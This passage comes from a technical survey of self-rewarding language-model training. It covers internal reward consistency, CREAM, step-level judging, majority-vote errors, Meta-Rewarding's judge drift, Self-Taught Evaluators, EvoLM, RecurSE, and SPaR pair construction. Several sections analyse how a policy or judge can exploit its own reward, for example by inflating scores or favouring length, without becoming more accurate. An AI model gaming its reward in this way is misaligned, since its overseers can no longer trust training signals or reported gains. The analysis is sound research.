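| Implicit reward | How much training has raised a response's probability | Wrong answer, 0.8 to 0.5 | Earlier preference pairs that rewarded correct working |
| Sample agreement | How often a final answer recurs | Wrong answer, 20 votes to 13 | A model that usually gets such sums right |

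### When two scores from one model disagree

A trained policy contains at least two of these scores, since developers can prompt it for a judgement and can also compute its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained Mistral-7B with the standard self-rewarding loop and found that its rubric scores and its implicit reward preferred different responses in about half of all pairs. The disagreement rate went from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third on freshly generated pairs, and from 50.0% to 48.3% on pairs the model had already trained on.

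Two scores will disagree about 50% of the time if either one is a guess, however good the other is. The prompted judge seems close to guessing here, because it was right about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known labels. The 50% disagreement rate is therefore probably better evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor judge than that two competent judges inside it conflict. The figures for pairs already used in training also suggest that the judge is inconsistent. Training had pushed the implicit reward towards the previous round's labels, so a new disagreement on one of those pairs largely means that the judge's verdict has changed.

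Self-Consistent Internal Rewards starts from unlabelled pairs of responses and labels them during training. At each step, it computes the preference probability implied by the model's implicit reward. It also prompts the model to compare the two responses directly, and averages the verdict over two judging prompts and both orders of the responses.

- It pulls the two probabilities together. If either score is confident, meaning that it gives one response more than 0.7, the other moves towards it. An extra term rewards decisive predictions, because otherwise both scores could agree by settling at 0.5.
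- It applies the DPO loss only to pairs on which the two scores prefer the same response.

On the coat question, the implicit reward gave the fluent response 0.57 and the averaged verdict gave it 0.65. Neither score is strong enough to change the other, but both favor the fluent response, so the pair passes the filter and DPO trains the model to prefer £80.

On average the method did well. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for Mistral-7B.

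| Source of preference labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Self-Consistent Internal Rewards | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

Starting from the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method raised the length-corrected win rate from 22.06% to 35.02%. On the same model, the rubric-score loop raised it only from 23.52% to 24.01%. The loop's uncorrected win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but its answers nearly doubled in length, which accounts for almost all of the apparent progress. Answers from Self-Consistent Internal Rewards also grew, from 953 to 1,941 characters on Mistral-7B, so the corrected figures matter for that method too. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed under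 any of the methods.

It is less clear that consistency produced the gain. When the team reran the last round without the loss that pulls the scores together, the win rate still rose from 18.49% to 22.69%, and without the agreement filter it reached 22.43%. Most of that round's improvement therefore remained when either part was removed. The comparison with rubric scores also changes the judgement format, when labelling happens and the data used to teach the model to judge. The new method uses 500 pairs with human preferences, each presented in four ways, whereas the rubric judge was trained on evaluations from Llama 3 70B Instruct.

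Agreement between two scores can be evidence that they are right. If the scores are right 60% and 70% of the time and err independently, they are right on about 78% of the pairs where they agree. Agreement adds nothing if one score is guessing, and it adds less than this calculation suggests if the two share errors. Training the scores to match increases their shared errors, because each picks up some of the other's mistakes, and this makes their agreement weaker evidence. The team still found higher accuracy on RewardBench where the two trained scores agreed, so some independent information evidently remained.

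### Agreement between successive models

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) compare the current model's ranking of responses with the previous round's, and treat the label as less reliable when the two differ. They argue that the standard loop forces a choice between responses of nearly equal quality and then trains on that choice as if it were certain.

For each prompt, the current model samples five responses and ranks them by implicit reward, with the original model as the reference. The previous model ranks the same five. Kendall's tau compares the rankings by taking the number of pairs in the same order, subtracting the number in opposite orders, and dividing by the total. Five responses make ten pairs, so if seven match and three do not, $\tau = 0.4$. The consistency rate averages this over prompts after rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1, and the loss uses it to mix ordinary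 DPO with DPO on the reversed pair:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\tau_x + 1}{2}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

With $\tau = 0.4$ on every prompt, $C$ is 0.7, the share of pairs that both models rank in the same order. Ordinary DPO always pushes the model to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, but the mixed loss stops doing so once the model prefers the chosen response with probability 0.7. At $C = 0.5$ the model learns no preference, and below that it learns to prefer the response it had ranked last.

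The results below are average accuracies on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and school mathematics, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both self-rewarding methods use the implicit reward.

| | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Standard loop, two rounds | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| CREAM, two rounds | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| External reward model with test-task labels, two rounds | 82.12 | 59.35 |

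Llama 2 lost more than nine points after two rounds without CREAM. With CREAM it gained about one point, compared with ten when it used accurate outside labels. CREAM reduced the harm from the weaker model's own labels but could not improve the labels themselves. On Llama 3, where the original rankings were presumably more useful, CREAM slightly outperformed the external reward model. In a longer run on Llama 3, the standard loop fell to 68.59% after five rounds, while CREAM peaked at 83.65% after three and ended at 82.73%. The training prompts came largely from the same five benchmarks, without their answers, so these gains may not carry over to other tasks.

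Two details complicate the explanation. In the published algorithm, $C$ is a single number for the whole round, so CREAM softens clear-cut and doubtful pairs equally, which lowers the model's confidence overall. Yet a version using the best of five hand-set constants reached only 81.29% on Llama 3. Perhaps the automatic value helps because it changes from round to round.

Wang and colleagues also report an average $C$ of 0.39 in the first round. They call this acceptable, although under their formula any value below 0.5 trains the model against its own ranking. (In another of their tables, the agreement between the first two CREAM models is 0.73, which is hard to reconcile with 0.39.) The low value may be a poor measure of reliability. The first round has no earlier reward to compare with, so the original model ranks responses by plain log-probability. The current model's reward subtracts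 that log-probability, which would tend to push the two rankings in opposite directions. In the next round $C$ rose to 0.92. Some of that rise may reflect real stability, but a model that hardly changes between rounds will also agree with its predecessor.

### Judging one step at a time

A judge can also evaluate less text at a time. Scores for whole responses are particularly poor on long mathematical solutions. In a test with GPT-4o, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* found that agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when the judge scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. The test changed both the amount of text and the method of judging, from scoring to comparison, so it does not show which change mattered more.

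On the coat question, a step-by-step judge would compare "25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100" with "the two changes cancel". Each step has one inference to check, and there is not as much fluent prose around the mistake.

The model first learns this kind of judging from examples produced with other models. To teach it the format, the team used solutions that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had divided into numbered steps, 28,889 in all. For the judging examples, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba, on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual reasoning steps. A tree search then produced alternative next steps for partly solved problems, and the fine-tuned Qwen model picked the best and worst at each point. o1 compared the two in both orders and explained its choice. The team kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the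 Qwen model, which left 4,679 examples. Yuan and colleagues used far less outside help.

From then on, the model judges its own steps. It writes six candidates for the next step, compares them with one another, and scores each by its number of wins. The highest scorer becomes the next step of the solution and the chosen half of a preference pair, with the lowest scorer as the rejected half. If all six tie, the model discards the previous step and redoes it. DPO then works as before, except that each probability is for one step, given the problem and the steps so far. The three rounds used only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems.

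The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| | Base model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, single steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 7B, whole solutions | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 72B, single steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

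Judging individual steps gave steadier progress than marking whole solutions, but most of the improvement came from seed training. The averages also depend heavily on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where one more solved problem adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. These sets account for about four-fifths of the 72B model's gain over the three rounds. The 7B model's result is more convincing because it gained 3.8 points on MATH, a much larger benchmark, while the 72B model gained 1.0.

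The judge hardly changed during self-rewarding. Seed training had raised its accuracy on 500 held-out step pairs from 57.2% to 92.8% for the 7B model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for the 72B model. After three rounds of self-rewarding, its accuracy was 92.2% and 95.6%. The policy improved over those rounds, so these results don't support the idea that the policy and the judge improve together. But the test left little room for improvement, because its pairs had passed the same agreement filter as the training data, which removes doubtful cases.

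On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length, so total length stayed about the same. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* takes this as a sign of better individual steps. But a judge that prefers whichever candidate step gets further through the solution would produce the same pattern. As steps get longer, judging them also becomes more like judging whole solutions.

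### Consistent and correct

Swapping the order of two responses, averaging several prompts, consulting the previous round's model and counting votes remove errors that vary from one try to the next, but not errors the model makes every time. If two successive models both treat equal percentage changes as cancelling out, their rankings will match on the coat question, and CREAM will treat the match as evidence that the wrong label is reliable.

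For majority voting, the analysis by Wang and colleagues makes this exact. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is right. With an odd number $m$ of independent samples,

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \;\begin{cases} \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2} & \text{if } \rho > \tfrac12 \\[2pt] \ge 1 - e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2} & \text{if } \rho < \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

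If the model gets the coat question right 60% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is wrong 32% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2% of the time. If it gets the question right 40% of the time, the figures are 68% and 98%. More samples make the label more stable in both cases, but in the second case the label is usually wrong. As the number of samples grows, the share of wrong labels across a set of prompts approaches the share of questions the model usually gets wrong, rather than zero.

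The model also cannot detect when its samples have voted decisively for a wrong answer, because the vote looks the same as a decisive vote for a right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two are generally impossible to tell apart without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only unstable votes, by making more cautious updates where the samples are split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

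Training can then entrench the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a false majority makes that answer more common in the next set of samples, which makes the next majority larger, until the model produces little else. The study also found that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so voting is least reliable on the questions where the model has most to learn.

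The usual accuracy figures can be high even when the majority vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose that on a hard question 6 of 33 samples share one wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 25 are wrong in various ways. The shared wrong answer wins the vote and gets all the positive reward, but 25 of the 33 rewards are still correct, because those 25 samples deserved zero and got it. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect. To correct such cases, *TRUER* trains a separate model on other problems with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities.

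## How the judge itself is trained

The standard self-rewarding loop trains only the policy, so any improvement in judging is a side effect, and in the earlier experiments it was small or absent. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) trains the judge directly by turning the model's own judgements into preference pairs. The team expected that if the judge never improved, the policy would either stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

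### Judging the judgements

One model plays three roles. It writes responses as the policy and scores them as the judge, using the additive five-point rubric from the original loop. It also acts as the meta-judge, reading the question, the rubric, and two of its own judgements of the same response, then deciding which judgement is more accurate.

Each round uses 5,000 prompts. The policy writes seven responses to each prompt, and the judge scores each response eleven times, for a total of up to 385,000 judgements. The average scores determine how the responses rank, and the ranking yields an ordinary preference pair for the policy.

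For each prompt, the meta-judge compares judgements of only one response, the one whose eleven scores vary most. If one judgement scores a response 2 and another scores it 5, at least one must be wrong, so there is an error to correct. The eleven judgements form 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, for up to 110 comparisons per prompt.

Like other model judges, the meta-judge may favour whichever text comes first. Wu and colleagues correct for this by counting all the wins in each position and giving the favoured position less weight:

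$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{win}_{1\text{st}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}$$

Suppose the judgement shown first wins 60 comparisons and the one shown second wins 40. A win in the first position then counts 0.4 and a win in the second counts 0.6, so each position totals 24 points.

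A "battle matrix" $B$ then records how much credit judgement $m$ earns against judgement $n$ over the two orders:

$$B_{mn} = \omega_1 F_{mn} + \omega_2 S_{mn}$$

Here $F_{mn}$ is 1 if $m$ wins when it appears first, and $S_{mn}$ is 1 if $m$ wins when it appears second. Each is 0 otherwise, including when the verdict is a tie or unreadable.

With the weights above, a judgement that wins in both orders scores 1 and its rival scores 0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgement comes first both times, each scores 0.4 and they tie.

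The last step turns the matrix into one rating $\varepsilon_m$ per judgement, in the manner of the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$\arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}$$

The fraction is $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$, so this is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to judgements instead of responses. Fitting all the comparisons together makes use of indirect evidence. Suppose A beats B in both orders, B beats C in both orders, and the meta-judge picks whichever of A and C comes first. The best-fitting ratings are about 0.91 for A, 0 for B and −0.91 for C, so A ranks above C even though they tied in direct comparison.

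The highest-rated judgement becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the response pairs. Because the meta-judge also tended to rate longer judgements higher, the team discarded pairs whose chosen judgement exceeded a length limit.

### Length control

The judge favours long responses too, which tends to lengthen the policy's answers from round to round. Wu and colleagues counter this when they select the response pairs. They treat all responses near the top score as equally good and choose the shortest of them, then treat all responses near the bottom score as equally bad and reject the longest. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the width of the two bands:

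$$\text{top band: } \left[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\right] \qquad \text{bottom band: } \left[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\right]$$

If the average scores run from 3.2 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band starts at $0.6 \times 4.8 + 0.4 \times 3.2 = 4.16$ and the bottom band ends at $0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.4 \times 4.8 = 3.84$. Here are seven responses with invented scores and lengths:

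| Average score | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 1,200 | 900 |

Without length control, the 2,400-character response would be chosen over the 900-character one, which would train the policy to write longer responses. With length control, the chosen response has 1,500 characters and the rejected one has 2,300. However, their scores differ by only 0.6 points instead of 1.6, and the closer two scores are, the more likely it is that the judge ordered them wrongly.

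The setting $\rho$ had to be adjusted by hand. Meta-Rewarding used $\rho = 0$ in the first round, with a cap of 2,500 characters on chosen responses, then 0.32 for the next two rounds and 0.4 for the last. In that last round, answers averaged 2,003 characters at 0.4 and would have averaged 2,212 at $\rho = 0$.

### The policy improved more clearly than the judge

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model that Meta released in 2024, so its scores are now dated. They are mainly useful for comparison with ordinary self-rewarding training, which the team ran from the same starting point with the same form of length control. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

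| | Seed model | After learning to grade | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 22.92 | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 22.92 | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

The total gain is large for an 8-billion-parameter model, and answers grew by only about 100 characters, so length does not explain the gain. Self-rewarding alone reached 35.5%, so most of the gain does not depend on the meta-judge. The two methods were 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and most of the meta-judge method's final 4-point advantage appeared in round 4, when neither method was still training the judge.

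The two runs differed in more than the meta-judge. The self-rewarding run used a length setting of $\rho = 0$ for three rounds and 0.1 for the fourth, and the team sometimes kept checkpoints from different points in training. The length setting alone probably doesn't account for the gap, since a fourth round of self-rewarding with $\rho = 0.3$ still reached only 35.83%. Repeating both runs would show how much of the difference is chance.

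The evidence on judging is weaker. The table shows the percentage of response pairs that the model's scores put in the same order as GPT-4 or people did, with ties counting as half in the GPT-4 tests. The first row uses 170 pairs of responses from the seed model, labelled by GPT-4. In the second row, the model under test picked the best and worst of seven of its own responses, which is closer to what happens in the training loop. The third row uses human rankings from Open Assistant.

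| Agreement with | Seed model | Self-rewarding, round 4 | Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | Meta-Rewarding, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on fixed pairs | 55.95 | 52.97 | 55.05 | 57.44 |
| GPT-4, on self-chosen pairs | 55.80 | 64.44 | 61.57 | 64.50 |
| People | 62.81 | 61.48 | 66.64 | 62.96 |

On the fixed pairs, the final judge beats the seed model by 1.5 points (two or three pairs out of 170) and the self-rewarding judge by about eight points. The sampling error on each figure is nearly 4 points. On self-chosen pairs, the two methods end level. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* emphasises a 12-point lead on this test, excluding ties, but that was in round 2, and the lead had shrunk to one point by round 4. Agreement with people rose by round 2 and then fell back to where it started. The team attributes the fall to the model's own responses becoming less like the human ones in the test.

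Training the judge may have helped for two rounds, and the policies trained with it did somewhat better, but the results do not show a lasting improvement in judging.

### Why judge training stopped after two rounds

In rounds 3 and 4 the team trained only on response pairs, because the meta-judge had become unreliable. When it compared two judgements with different scores, it preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2, after one round of training. It also picked the judgement shown first more often, with the rate rising from 44% to 68% of comparisons, and from 48% to 88% when the two scores were equal.

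A preference for higher scores reinforces itself. The meta-judge marks generous judgements as chosen, DPO makes the judge more generous, and more responses score near the maximum. This change in the judge's standards, caused by the training it takes part in, is called judge drift. On a fixed set of responses from the seed model, the average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, entirely because of changes in the judge.

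Scores bunched near 5 distinguish good responses from bad ones less well. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Sending the most disputed response to the meta-judge may have sped up the drift toward high scores, because wide disagreement produces pairs with large score differences, where the bias can have more effect.

The correction for position could not solve this problem. It equalises the total credit that each position earns, but if the meta-judge picks whichever judgement comes first, the comparison gives no information about which one is better. Wu and colleagues report that this positional bias hindered further improvement in round 3, and that the drift towards high scores was one reason the judge became worse at distinguishing between responses.

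### The regress

Training a judge with a meta-judge leaves open what makes the meta-judge's judgments correct. A fourth role could judge the meta-judge, but the same question would apply to that role.

The regress would be harmless if each level had an easier task than the one below. There is some reason to think this is the case, because comparing two finished judgements may take less skill than writing a good one. The meta-judge also compares eleven attempts at judging the same response. Even if only three of them identify a factual error, its choices can train the judge to identify such errors more often.

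Meta-judging cannot correct an error that all eleven judgements share, because there is no better judgement to choose. Nothing in the loop keeps the meta-judge's standards fixed either. The meta-judge never trains on preference pairs of its own, but it shares weights with the judge, so training the judge also changes the meta-judge. The jump from 63% to 98% in one round shows how fast this can happen. Meta-Rewarding therefore moves the problem of an unchecked judge up a level, to the meta-judge, whose accuracy nobody measured during training.

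One solution is to train the judge on labels that do not come from a judgement. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, trains its judge on pairs made inside the loop but requires that the labels not depend on the judge's own signals.

### Making one response worse on purpose

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) label which of two responses is better based on how each was produced. A language model first answers an instruction. It then writes a modified instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to that one. The second answer should be a worse reply to the original instruction than the first.

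For example, if the original question is why the Moon always shows us the same face, the modified version might be why the Moon's shape seems to change over a month. A fluent, accurate and well-organised explanation of the Moon's phases doesn't answer the original question, so a judge cannot find the better response by style alone.

The judge receives both responses in random order and generates 15 sampled judgements, each with reasoning. The team keeps one whose verdict matches the constructed label, or drops the example if none does. They fine-tune the original model on the kept judgements, use the fine-tuned model to judge the examples again, and repeat. Starting from the original model each time prevents small changes from accumulating in the weights, but each new judge is still trained on the previous judge's judgements.

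The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its accuracy on RewardBench, the main test, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of training and 88.3% after five, or 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 judgements. Its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench pairs rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. With human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the same procedure reached a higher RewardBench accuracy after one round, 85.6%, but levelled off at 87.0%.

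Accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but on reasoning pairs only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training prompts came from a reasoning category. This suggests that the judge learned more about checking relevance than about checking reasoning, since it can reject an answer to the wrong question without checking any of its steps. Asking the model directly for a bad answer did not produce better labels, and a judge trained on them reached 80.7% after one round.

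Real correctness labels seem to help where constructed ones do not. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on GPT-4o's judgements and on preference data with known labels, including mathematical solutions marked right or wrong. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for a later Self-Taught Evaluator based on Llama 3.1 70B. Its lead came mainly from reasoning, where it scored 98.8% against 88.4%. The Self-Taught Evaluator was slightly ahead on difficult chat pairs. The two judges started from different models, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

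The filter also depends on the label being correct. If the "worse" answer is actually better, the team discards every correct judgement and trains on a mistaken one. This is presumably rare when the modified instruction is clearly different, but it limits how subtle the differences between answers can be. Producing an answer that is wrong for the original question is much easier than producing one that is only slightly worse and labelling it reliably.

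### Learning to write the criteria

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's work between two models. A rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and a small judge with fixed weights, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the responses against them. The rubric generator shares its weights with the policy, which is Qwen3-8B.

A rubric earns a high reward if it leads the small judge to give the preferred response $a^+$ a much higher score than the other response $a^-$:

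$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)\big) + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the rubric, $J$ the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the rubric follows the required layout. A well-formed rubric that produces scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a reward of $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. The policy trains on the judge's scores for 50 steps, then the rubric generator trains for 50, and the two keep alternating. Both use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

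*EvoLM* labels the current policy's response as better than one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. It also uses two other sources of pairs, one of them much like the modified instructions of Wang and colleagues. The paper describes all three sources as active by default, but its comparison of settings lists the time-based pairs alone as the main version. That version has a policy score of 69.3, compared with 67.8 for all three together.

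The labels depend on the assumption that later responses are better, which is close to what a self-rewarding loop is supposed to prove. They are mostly right if the policy is improving. But if its responses are only getting longer or more confident, a rubric that rewards length or confidence will separate new responses from old ones just as well. The fixed judge cannot prevent this because it applies whatever criteria it is given.

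Trained rubrics separated responses better. The small judge scored 46.0% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, when it used them, compared with 36.6% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues report the lead over GPT-4.1 as 25.7%, which is the relative increase. The policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks with the trained rubrics, 66.7% with GPT-4.1's, and 67.5% with the untrained Qwen3-8B's.

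Those averages depend on a few tests. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, the policy scored 86.2% with trained rubrics and 58.7% with GPT-4.1's, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference in their averages. The advantage of trained rubrics over untrained ones comes entirely from two programming benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended conversation among the twelve, the policy scored 42.2% with trained rubrics and 45.9% with untrained ones.

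The trained rubrics show why. One training example asks for the largest area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 48. The untrained generator lists five general requirements, such as using the perimeter formula correctly. The trained generator puts 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. Because it has already solved the problem, the small judge only has to look for that number. This works well when the generator can solve the problem, but it helps less when there is no single answer. It also means that errors can now enter through the rubric. If the generator treats a 25% rise and a 25% cut as cancelling out, its rubric for the coat question will give £80 as the answer, and the judge will mark the correct answer, £75, as wrong.

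The policy scored between 66.5% and 69.3% with small judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend by judge size. It scored 67.9% with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, but *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, which appears to describe another version of the same method, reports 70.0% with a judge of that size. That version rewards a rubric for ordering the pair correctly, whatever the margin. Differences of a point or two between settings are therefore hard to interpret.

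### A copy that audits the judge

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the meta-judge idea and needs no constructed labels. Its judge receives a response and a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning, and answers YES or NO to each criterion. A copy of the judge with identical weights then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4, and this score is the only reward. The copy takes on the judge's new weights after every training step.

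The team's first design shows how shared weights can corrupt the reward. The copy also answered YES or NO, saying whether the judge had assessed each criterion correctly, and the reward was the share of YES answers. Training that made the judge more likely to write YES made the copy more likely to write it too. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy gave a score from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%.

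Changing the output format removed one shortcut, but the reward still stops tracking accuracy if training goes on too long. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B. The middle column shows the checkpoint the team selected, from around step 130, and the last column shows step 200.

| | Start | Selected checkpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult validation criteria (%) | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| HealthBench, medical answers (%) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
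| RubricBench, preference pairs (%) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| CheckEval, summaries (correlation) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| ProfBench, professional tasks (%) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

Accuracy on the validation criteria was still rising at the end of training, but scores on all four outside tests had declined, two of them to below their starting level. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong one. The decline was milder on the other two models tested, and one of them was still improving on RubricBench at the end.

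Liu and colleagues pick the stopping point with an index that also measures the copy:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

$A$ is the judge's accuracy on 100 human-checked prompts, and $e$ is the average error of the copy's scores, as a fraction of the 4-point scale. The error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, both of which can be wrong. At the selected checkpoint, $V$ was 0.742 and $A$ was about 0.737, which implies that the copy's scores were off by an average of roughly one point on the 4-point scale. The reward was evidently useful despite being quite inaccurate. With only 100 prompts, the 95% interval for $V$ ran from 0.685 to 0.797, so the exact peak is uncertain.

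The RecurSE paper argues that the judge and its auditor need to improve together. Results on the validation criteria support this, since accuracy there peaked at 62.7% when the auditor was a copy of the judge fixed at its original weights. Results with a separate, larger auditor of 27 billion parameters are less clear. The judge trained with it nearly matched RecurSE on the validation criteria and slightly beat it on RubricBench and CheckEval, but fell to 79.8% on HealthBench, below the untrained judge.

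The improved judge was also somewhat more useful for training a policy. DPO on its labels raised Qwen3.6-27B from 80.9% to 81.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while labels from the untrained judge lowered the score to 79.0%. Scores on two tests of following guidelines and procedures improved by about 2 points each.

### How much help comes from outside

None of these judges learned from its own output alone.

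| Method | Source of the label | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | The meta-judge's comparison of two judgements | Evaluation examples filtered by human rankings; prompts by Llama 2-Chat 70B |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | An answer to a modified instruction counts as worse | 20,582 human-written prompts; Mixtral, another company's model, wrote the response pairs and the first judgements |
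| EvoLM | A later response counts as better | About 271,000 prompts from a public collection; a separate small judge |
| RecurSE | A score from a copy of the judge | Criteria from a public collection; responses by 16 models; 100 human-checked prompts to decide when to stop |

By the strict definition, Self-Taught Evaluators is not self-rewarding, since a different model wrote the responses and no policy learned from the judge in the loop. Its label also depends the least on the judge's opinion. RecurSE comes closest to a self-contained reward, but it needed human labels to decide when to stop. Those labels never entered the reward, but the team used them to choose which judge to keep, much as Claude 2 was used to choose which checkpoints to keep in the original loop. The labels were also used to measure the auditor's accuracy directly during training, which was never done for the meta-judge.

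## Building preference pairs by revision and tree search

Even a perfect judge only identifies the better of two responses, so training on the pair is affected by every difference between them, relevant or not. Suppose the instruction is to write a story that ends with "The devil is in the details". One sample retells *Little Red Riding Hood* and ends correctly, while another retells *Hansel and Gretel* and leaves out the required sentence. DPO raises the probability of the whole first story and lowers that of the whole second one, so most of the update comes from differences in plot rather than the ending.

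Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *SPaR* to argue against pairing independent samples. Their method revises the story with the wrong ending until the ending is right, so the pair contains two versions of the same story.

### Accidental and systematic differences

How much harm an irrelevant difference does depends on whether it favours one side. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that would minimise the DPO loss if chosen responses came from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

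$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If *Little Red Riding Hood* is as common among the chosen stories as among the rejected ones, the ratio is 1, so the choice of tale cancels out, given enough data. But with $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, which greatly magnifies any lasting imbalance. Suppose 60% of chosen responses contain a bulleted list, compared with 50% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's, and nothing else separates them. The best-fitting policy would then write a list about 98% of the time. Real training stops far short of that optimum but moves toward it.

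Uncontrolled differences between chosen and rejected responses can harm training even when a stronger model writes the chosen ones. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected responses. For the chosen ones, GPT-4 Turbo either revised those answers as little as possible or wrote new ones from scratch. DPO on the from-scratch pairs lowered the model's accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by 5.0 points even at the best checkpoint. Training the model to imitate the same GPT-4 Turbo answers, with no rejected responses, raised accuracy by up to 2.45 points. The answers were evidently good enough to learn from, so the drop came from contrasting them with the rejected responses.

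### How SPaR makes a pair

SPaR needs no stronger model during its training rounds. It starts the policy and a refiner, which judges and rewrites responses, from the same base model and then trains them separately. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to an instruction that contains several constraints.
2. The refiner checks a response against each constraint and decides whether it follows the whole instruction. It does this five times, and the majority verdict counts.
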